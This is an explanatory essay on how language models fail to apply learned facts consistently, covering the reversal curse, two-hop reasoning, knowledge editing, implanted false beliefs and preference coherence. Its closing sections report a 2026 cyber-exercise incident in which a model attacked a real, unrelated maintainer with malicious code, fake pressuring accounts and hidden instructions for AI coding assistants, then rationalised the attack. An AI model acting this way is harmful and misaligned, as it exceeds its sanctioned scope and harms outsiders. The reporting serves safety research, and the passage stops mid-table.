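Egan's driver saves work by not applying every piece of news to everything it affects. A language model that learns a new fact also often fails to apply it everywhere it is relevant. If researchers invent the fact, they control which texts mention it and can measure how widely the model applies it.

One such invented fact is that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. Someone who learned this could say who Barrington is and who directed the film. They could also combine it with other facts about the film, and might think of Barrington when choosing guests for a festival. Each use is further than the last from the sentence that taught them the fact.

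### Asking the question backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of facts that paired a name with a description. In one set, the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". In another, the description came first. Each set had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. They then asked the model new questions in both orders.

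| Order in the training text | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The reverse column reflects more than weak recall, because when GPT-3 was given the description of a person from the name-first set, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The training data also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help. Yet models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference itself.

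The fine-tuned model is like a phone book that can be searched by name but not by number. Training scores the model's predictions of the next word, so training on the sentence about Barrington rewards predicting the film from her name, but not her name from the film.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals.

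A model shouldn't reverse every statement it reads. For example, it shouldn't conclude from "cats are animals" that all animals are cats. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a properly inverted relation, such as "directed" and "was directed by". Berglund's facts meet this requirement because each description was meant to fit only one person.

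Other kinds of training largely remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% of reversed questions right on a task where Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also helped a great deal. They argue that adding more text wouldn't be enough, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words.

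But a model that can answer in both directions may still not have a single record of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two kinds of gap-filling training. One raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 86%, and the other raised it to 45%. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never required the model to fill in the name. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse still produced very different activity. A simple classifier couldn't tell from the difference in activity between two statements whether they were a fact and its reverse or two different facts.

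This looks more like having two phone books than one that can be searched both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that they tested only for simple, linear links between the two records, so a more complicated link could exist. If the records are separate, later training could presumably change one without changing the other.

By 2026, models could often get around the problem by reasoning in writing before they answered. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined 13 models and distinguished facts that a model had stored but couldn't state directly from facts it hadn't stored. In models built for reasoning, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of these stored facts and at most 20% of the others. Thinking first also helped GPT-5 more with reversed questions (19 percentage points) than with direct ones (12 points).

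A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might list famous actors and recall the mother of each. This is slow, but it can work if her son is on the list. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing down related facts helps a model recall the one it needs, much as the letters "Sal" help someone remember Salem. The extra text also helped whatever its content, apparently by letting the model do more computation before answering. But a model may make up one of the related facts, which makes a false final answer more likely.

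### Combining it with a second fact

Suppose the model also learns, from a separate text, that *A Journey Through Time* takes place in Lisbon. To answer "In which city does Daphne Barrington's film take place?", it must connect Barrington to the film and the film to Lisbon. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A model can answer it immediately or use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out the steps first.

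Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented married couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay comes from a city called Showing. For 450 pairs of facts like these, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so the models could learn to combine facts. For another 243 pairs, the data included only the separate facts.

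On those 243 pairs, the models answered questions about each fact almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer the two-hop questions immediately, they did no better than chance. They could combine two facts without writing out the steps if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

The results were also better when one of the facts came from pretraining. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. It correctly answered over 99% of questions about the new facts, about 65% of those about the old ones, and about 20% of those that required both. If the model could always combine the facts it knew, the last figure should have been about 64%, so it missed roughly two-thirds of the questions for which it had both facts.

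Balesni and colleagues suspected that a network learns one representation of "Hay" for producing it as an answer and another for looking up facts about Hay. They also tried forcing the network to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it would retrieve them in the right order, but this didn't help.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the suspected mismatch in a small eight-layer network. The network learned many abstract facts, along with two-hop questions about some of them. It could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step of a question in training, but otherwise it always failed. The lower layers correctly worked out the intermediate item (the film, in Barrington's case). The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but for facts that had appeared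 only on their own in training, they had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output.

The network passes through its layers only once, and it identifies the title in the late layers, after the early layers where it would have to look up facts about that title. Writing out "*A Journey Through Time*" solves this, because the title then enters the network at the first layer like any other text. Sending the network's internal result through the same layers a second time also solves it. A network that Zhang and colleagues built to do this succeeded on every kind of two-hop question.

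The training text matters too. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and details such as a birthday and an employer. A small model trained only on separate biographies answered 97% of simple questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions such as "When is X's friend's birthday?" The researchers then added training text that combined such facts for some of the people. In the best version, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who were left out of its later training on questions. For people outside the group, accuracy never rose above 2%.

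Even the 76% may partly reflect memorization, because the added text had already stated combined facts about these people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% for everyone.

Large models trained on ordinary text do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, but in some tests the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

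| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored at best 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain because users can't turn off its reasoning, and Greenblatt could only discard answers that came with visible reasoning.

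When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The models therefore had more trouble retrieving facts from their weights when they needed them than handling the number of steps.

### When training connects the dots

A model can also learn a fact by combining scattered training examples, even if none of them states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and places with code names. One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no text stated this, and the researchers left out all cities within 2,000 km of it. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often identify what country City 50337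 was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning.

In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of single flips, or could define a function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 did better when trained on the examples than when given up to 200 of them in its prompt, which is the opposite of what happens with reversed facts. But the ability was unreliable, and the model failed to learn some functions at all. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training texts to explain patterns in later ones.

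A model trained on hundreds of distances from City 50337 can connect the city to French food, but a model trained on separate texts about Barrington and her film doesn't connect her to Lisbon. One likely reason is that treating City 50337 as Paris makes its distances easier to predict, so training directly rewards the link to Paris. Training on the Barrington texts doesn't reward linking her to Lisbon.

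The link between the code name and Paris is also in a more useful place. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity wherever the code name appears can produce this kind of ability. Training may therefore just make the code name act like the word "Paris", which lets the model use everything it has already learned about Paris. By contrast, the model may retrieve Barrington's film only in its later layers, too late to look up where the film takes place.

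### Changing a fact the model already has

A new fact about an unknown director contradicts nothing, but when a new fact replaces an old one, the old one's consequences have to change too. Some methods edit a fact by directly changing a few of a model's weights, without retraining it on new text. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested how such edits affect related facts.

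One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then list Prince among the brother's siblings, include the brother among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince), and still name the same mother for Prince. The researchers counted only edits that had worked when tested with a direct question, and only related facts that the model had known beforehand. Even so, average scores were mostly between 38% and 66%.

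The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Edited GPT-2 models kept unaffected facts about the same person, such as who Prince's mother was, only 34–39% of the time. They correctly answered questions about an edit's logical consequences 27–39% of the time, depending on the editing method.

When Cohen and colleagues left Llama's weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, its average score was 29 points higher than after editing. As with reversed facts, models can work out the consequences of a statement much better when it is in the prompt than when it is in their weights.

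Newer methods do less damage, but their edits don't travel much further. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits about well-known subjects. After edits with AlphaEdit, a recent method, the model kept the edited question's other correct answers, such as Prince's real siblings, in every test. It drew the right logical consequences only 21% of the time, and it never gave the new answer when a question identified Prince indirectly, such as through his record company. SUIT's own method scored 26% and 0% on those last two tests.

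The old fact may also survive the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that original facts remain in edited models, and that masking a small part of the network can bring them back, even facts that weren't used to find the mask. In this respect the models resemble the readers of the warehouse story, who kept the withdrawn report along with its correction. But a wrong answer is a clear sign of two conflicting records only when it repeats the old fact. In a sample of wrong answers from an edited Llama, 20.5% did so, 45% amounted to "unknown", and the rest were other mistakes.

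### Using it in practical work

Someone planning a festival of films about Lisbon might ask a model whom to invite. The request mentions neither Barrington nor her film, so the model has to recall both on its own. It may fail to use the fact here even if it can state it when asked.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this kind of use with 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They gave the facts to Llama 3.3 70B by putting a persuasive instruction in the prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, or fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true.

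They then asked the model to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. For most facts, both the prompts and the documents affected how the model did these tasks, while direct edits to the weights mostly failed to. A false law of gravity changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. With enough documents, then, a new fact can affect answers that are several steps of reasoning away from it.

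The beliefs from documents also mostly survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions, whereas beliefs from prompts often did not. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to believe what the prompt told them. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs still gave way to repeated objections more easily than those from documents.

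Slocum and colleagues also found some clearly divided beliefs. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they showed it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

The model identified the error when asked to look for errors but relied on it when asked to calculate, which is almost the reverse of a useful quarantine.

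In the same experiments, the researchers deliberately created a partition that did help. Without precautions, the fine-tuned models brought up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations, so the team put a marker at the start of each invented document and mixed in ordinary web pages. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the marker ties the knowledge to contexts where the marker appears and partly suppresses it elsewhere. That paper omitted both precautions to make the knowledge more readily available. A model helping with a tax return does better without bringing up oven temperatures, but the same partition could keep it from using the implanted fact in a recipe.

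### What stops an update

No single explanation covers all these gaps. One-directional retrieval explains the reversal curse well, since training the model to predict the name fixes the problem, and accuracy stays at zero without such training. The model's knowledge is partitioned, but its answers needn't contradict each other, because it can fail to produce Barrington's name at all.

Separate records make contradictions possible, so they are closer to the conflicting fragments in Egan's examples. The two laws of gravity are the best example of such a conflict, because the model's behavior followed one law and it could generate arguments for the other. The evidence from edited models is weaker, since most of their wrong answers didn't repeat the old fact.

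The benefit of filler suggests that models fail at two-hop questions partly because they lack computation. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Written reasoning also adds sequential steps, because each new word passes through the whole network. Failing to work something out isn't in itself fragmentation. Someone who hasn't yet multiplied 37 by 43 doesn't have divided beliefs about arithmetic. But Zhang's small network did have partitioned knowledge, because it could use the second fact when the question named the intermediate item but not after working out that item itself.

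Too little variety in the training text is one cause of partitions. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts spread further when the documents were diverse than when they were paraphrases of one description. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) likewise found that models could use new knowledge more widely when they learned it through stories instead of isolated facts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) had a model draw inferences from its training texts while they were in the prompt, then added the inferences to the training data, so the necessary work of connecting facts to one another was done before training. This improved the model's later use of the facts.

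### Whether the gap saves anything

Working out consequences only when they are needed can save a lot of storage. Each of Karmim's invented people has six details, a friend and an enemy. That makes 12 two-hop facts per person, such as the friend's birthday, and 24 three-hop facts, such as the birthday of the friend's enemy. The number doubles with every further hop. Storing all the answers up to ten hops would add 6,132 facts per person to the original eight.

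Working out a new fact's consequences only when someone asks about them can also save work. Suppose the fact has 1,000 consequences, and each takes a page of reasoning to work out. Doing this before training takes 1,000 pages. Waiting takes one page per question, which means fewer pages unless users ask more than 1,000 such questions. Users of a popular model might easily ask more than that about a famous person's new job, but not about Daphne Barrington's film.

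But neither saving requires a model to fail when it has to answer immediately. The network that Zhang's team repaired didn't store the answers to two-hop questions. It used one set of four layers twice instead of eight different layers, so it needed about as much computation as before and fewer weights. In that case the gap saved nothing and was a by-product of how the network was built. The reversal curse isn't obviously a saving either. One record of a fact takes less space than two, but a single record that worked in both directions would save just as much.

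The gap doesn't reduce the computation needed for learning either, since training adjusts every weight for each text anyway. Models leave consequences out because training on these texts rarely rewards working them out. Doing so on demand happens to take fairly little computation, which is a good reason to design models to reason in writing but doesn't explain how the gap arose.

The argument works only for gaps that reasoning can close. When a two-hop question mentions Barrington, a model can write down her film, then its setting, and answer correctly, though this takes longer. Reasoning helps much less against the false facts implanted in Slocum's experiments. The team gave a fine-tuned Qwen model up to about 1,200 tokens to think and told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew, but its belief in those facts hardly changed. The model seldom reversed an answer it had settled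 on early in its reasoning, so further thinking mostly elaborated on whichever record came up first.

A gap that reasoning can close stays open if the model doesn't reason in the right way. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, leading models had to think first to recall 10–20% of the facts in its tests. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, although further training with rewards for correct answers can improve this. Like the friend on the stairs, a model may need a question to prompt it to recall a fact. The festival organiser's request doesn't ask about Barrington, so the model has to search its memory for films about Lisbon without any sign that it knows of one.

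## Larger and more capable models: whether coherence grows

A more capable model might think of Daphne Barrington when planning the festival, even though nobody had mentioned her, but its knowledge wouldn't necessarily be less divided overall. Egan's argument gives two reasons for division, saving work and containing errors, and greater resources affect them differently.

### What more resources should change

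The need to save work weakens only slowly as computing power grows. An agent that checks a fragment exhaustively can add just one proposition to it each time its computing power doubles. More capable models usually have more beliefs as well, so they have more to reconcile. A model with ten times as many beliefs has about a hundred times as many pairs of beliefs. If it also has ten times the computing power, it can compare ten times as many pairs, but the share it can compare falls to about a tenth. It could find more contradictions than a smaller model and still contain more that it hasn't found.

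A model that is good at guessing which beliefs might conflict will do much better than one that compares them all. But many of the gaps in today's networks, such as the reversal curse, don't save any computation, so cheaper computing is no particular reason to expect them to close.

The need to contain errors could even grow with capability, because a more capable agent would think of more uses for a doubtful belief. If the woman at the cricket ground had 50 other uses for her belief instead of five, each losing her 1.2 points on average, believing every glimpse for every purpose would leave her with 7.8 − 60 = −52.2 points. Using her glimpses only for ducking would still earn her 7.8.

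This holds only while her sources are unreliable and she can neither hold a belief at the right level of confidence nor mark it by source. The design rationale therefore implies that division stops being useful for containing errors once an agent is good at handling doubt. It gives no simple prediction about whether capable agents will be unified or divided.

### Pressures towards a single view

A well-known argument that capable agents must be coherent starts from the losses that inconsistent choices can cause. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. It ends up with the fruit it started with and three pence less.

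Someone with conflicting beliefs can lose money by betting on them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass by June and a 50% chance that it will pass by December, and will bet at those odds. A trader can sell the forecaster a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if the bill passes by June, and buy one from the forecaster for 50p that pays £1 if it passes by December. The trader makes at least 10p whatever happens, because a bill that passes by June has also passed by December. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured how inconsistent a model's forecasts were by the profit such a trader could make. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, so training for accuracy may also make forecasts somewhat more consistent.

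The argument shows that an inconsistent agent has something to gain from becoming coherent, but not that it will. The agent loses the three pence only if someone offers it all three trades, and it could avoid the loss by remembering that it has just given up an apple. If its preferences are consistent within each context, it loses only when a series of trades spans more than one context. And training corrects an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the training score.

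Training on long tasks penalises some inconsistencies. If a model writing a program stores dates with the day first and later reads them with the month first, the program will fail its tests and the model will miss its reward. But the penalty applies only within a task. A model that says one thing in a conversation and acts on another in a programming job is not penalised, because no test compares the two. So we should expect training on long tasks to make models more coherent within a task than across different kinds of situation.

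Shared representations are another possible source of coherence, since a single record of a fact can improve predictions in many contexts. But the digit-recognising network that Csordás and colleagues trained shared few weights between tasks until it had no unused ones left. A larger network has more weights, so it may have less need to share them.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect incoherence. A language model acts one step at a time, and very few possible systems that work this way would consistently pursue a fixed goal. Training has to create that tendency, which may get harder as models gain more ways to act. Errors also build up over many steps unless something corrects them, and an agent in the real world often can't go back and try again.

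### Preferences that fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then measured how often three choices formed a circle, like the agent's preferences about fruit. Random choices would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

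Larger models' choices also fitted a single ranking better, once the researchers allowed for some random noise. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, as the standard theory of rational choice requires.

Some of this coherence comes from the method. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent rather than inconsistent. Pooling can't explain the whole trend, because larger models still had clearer preferences after it. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites other evidence of instability. Rozen and colleagues found that how consistent a model's values look depends strongly on how researchers ask about them, and Gu and colleagues found that the preferences models state differ substantially from those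 their choices reveal.

*Utility Engineering* shows signs of such a difference too. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum, even the largest chose their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time. That is still far better than chance, given how many paintings a museum holds.

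Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect how hard a model works. They fitted a ranking to the choices of each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked near the top or, in a matching prompt, near the bottom. Other models judged the two entries without knowing about the prizes.

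| Comparison between two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% |

The high-ranked prizes made no detectable difference, though the other rows show that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell. A ranking that guides choices between A and B but not the writing of an essay looks like a fragment, because it is consistent within itself but limited to one kind of task. A more ordinary explanation is that the models may adjust the quality of their work to their instructions and treat a sponsor's plans as irrelevant. Their work did improve when the prompt included a plea. A person who would rather fund a children's hospital than a sculpture might also write an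 equally good essay for either, but because they always do their best, which the models had not been doing.

### One ranking or several

A model can have few circular preferences and still not have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that many models' choices come from several rankings, each consistent within itself. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time it chooses between an apple, a banana and a cherry:

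| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Banana | Cherry |
| 2 | Banana | Cherry | Apple |
| 3 | Cherry | Apple | Banana |

The apple beats the banana in rankings 1 and 3, so the model chooses it two times in three. It also chooses the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple, two times in three. The model's majority choices therefore form a cycle, although none of the rankings contains one.

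A single ranking with ordinary random noise can't produce this pattern. Under such a ranking, a model that chooses the apple over the banana two times in three, and the banana over the cherry two times in three, must choose the apple over the cherry at least two times in three. A model can also break this rule without forming a circle. For example, it might choose the apple over the banana 90% of the time and the banana over the cherry 90% of the time, but the apple over the cherry only 60% of the time. Such a model could pass Mazeika's test for circles and still not fit a single noisy ranking.

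Chawla and colleagues asked seven openly available models to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a dilemma about a runaway car, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the answers were more inconsistent than a single noisy ranking could explain. This remained true when the researchers analyzed each wording and option order separately. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

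The researchers then estimated how many rankings it takes to explain each model's answers. The estimate is 1 if a single ranking explains all the answers, 2 if two rankings contribute equally, and about 1.4 if one contributes 90% and another 10%. The table shows an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one from each of two families. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

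| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |

The larger Qwen model needed fewer rankings for everything except the moral dilemmas. The larger Gemma model needed fewer for the dilemmas but more for the jokes. The figures of 2.81 and 2.97 are shaky because the fitting procedure didn't converge properly. The models in each pair also differ in age and training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it doesn't suggest that models become uniform in every subject as they improve.

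The results for cities and isotopes bear most directly on belief, because those questions have right answers. But the rankings aren't quite fragments in Egan's sense, because each of Egan's fragments guides behaviour in certain circumstances, whereas the statistical model picks a ranking at random every time. Having separate fragments is of little benefit if they are used at random. The results would match Egan's picture much more closely if researchers found that particular rankings came up in particular contexts.

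Models are also inconsistent when they put numbers on preferences. If a model judges that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also judge that £10 would make up for getting the clock instead of the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' judgements this way and concluded that no single set of values could faithfully summarise them.

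### Systematic and inconsistent errors

*Hot Mess* instead measures whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts the same task. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, meaning its average answer is wrong, and the second's is all variance, meaning its answers scatter around a correct average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

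Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50 has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A larger model with a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 20 has a quarter of the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

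Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

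Averaging several attempts reduced the variance as expected, to about a tenth with ten attempts. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

A high score on this measure doesn't show that a model has fragmented beliefs, since a person with a single view of the world and an unsteady hand would also show high variance. Fragmented beliefs can also produce consistent errors. The friend who goes upstairs to check email might do so in every power cut, which would count as pure bias. To detect fragmentation, researchers have to change the context and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did after an incident in 2026.

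### An attack on a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In July 2026 it asked several models to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 attempts, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

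In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted the code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

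Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. When a model's record of its work on a task gets too long, a program has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that made the people sound simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for instance, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence, and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the maintainer.

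With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as attacking, so not every run went as far as the original incident.

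Five other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm someone. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Three readings of the gap

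On the fragmentation reading, Mythos 5 had the information that the maintainer was real and used it to answer questions but not to choose its next step in the attack. The friend in the power cut likewise knew that computers need electricity and went upstairs anyway. The models also often attacked without explicitly reasoning about the harm, which fits this reading. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in this experiment included any such reasoning.

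Unlike with the power cut, the clarifications were in the summary Mythos 5 was working from, so the model didn't have to recall them. But the summary still listed the attack among the next steps. The model could have followed the plan in one part of its notes without applying the facts in another. That would also explain why the order not to attack, which cancelled the plan directly, worked much better than the clarifications.

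A second reading is that Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real and didn't care enough to stop. Someone who parks in a disabled bay can sincerely say that doing so is wrong without having divided beliefs. Some evidence from a broader test, in which the institute put eight models through 100 simulated exercises with a similar temptation, fits this reading. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and in 40% of its attacking runs it reasoned explicitly about possible real-world consequences. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account, while models like Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

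But indifference to harm doesn't explain why the model attacked with all 16 clarifications in place. According to one of them, nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. A model that accepted this and cared only about the flag would have tried something else. It might have attacked as a long shot after running out of better ideas, but the summary also suggested returning to the permitted parts of the network.

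Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third reading, motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions shift towards whatever would allow it to continue. Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 bad arguments of this kind, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than the other models did, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so they weren't simply due to a lack of ability.

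In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned the model after each step of the attack. As the attack went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it find the flag. A second model judged that the new evidence was against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of these runs, and supported a link in only one.

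If Mythos 5 had one stable fragment for answering questions and another for attacking, its answers should have stayed the same. Instead, they seem to have gradually come to reflect the beliefs that served the task. This made the model more coherent, but by bringing its answers into line with the mistake behind its actions. We would expect roughly this if training on long tasks rewards only consistency within a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that helps to complete tasks, whether or not it is sound, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to settle the question.

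Two experiments could help tell the readings apart. The researchers could ask Mythos 5 whether the attack would hurt someone, leave its answer in the record, and let it continue. Separately, they could show it that the attack was useless for finding the flag.

| Reading | After saying that the attack would harm someone | After learning that the attack is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Divided beliefs | Stops, because the answer brings the fact into use | Stops if the news reaches the beliefs that guide the attack |
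| Knowing and not caring | Continues | Stops |
| Motivated reasoning | Finds a reason to doubt its answer and continues | Finds a reason to think the attack will work and continues |

The readings are compatible. A model that gave more weight to the maintainer's interests might have checked its bad arguments more carefully, and a division between answering and acting would make it easier for such arguments to persist.

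Another complication is that the follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that privately suspected this would have been right to think nobody would get hurt. Mythos 5 said in only 9% of the replications of the incident that its tool results might be simulated, so such suspicion probably isn't the main explanation. The problem is more serious for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs in the broader test that its tool results were fabricated.

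### Whether the newest models are more coherent

The broader test measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, which gives some idea of how this behaviour has changed as models have improved.

| Company | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%; GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
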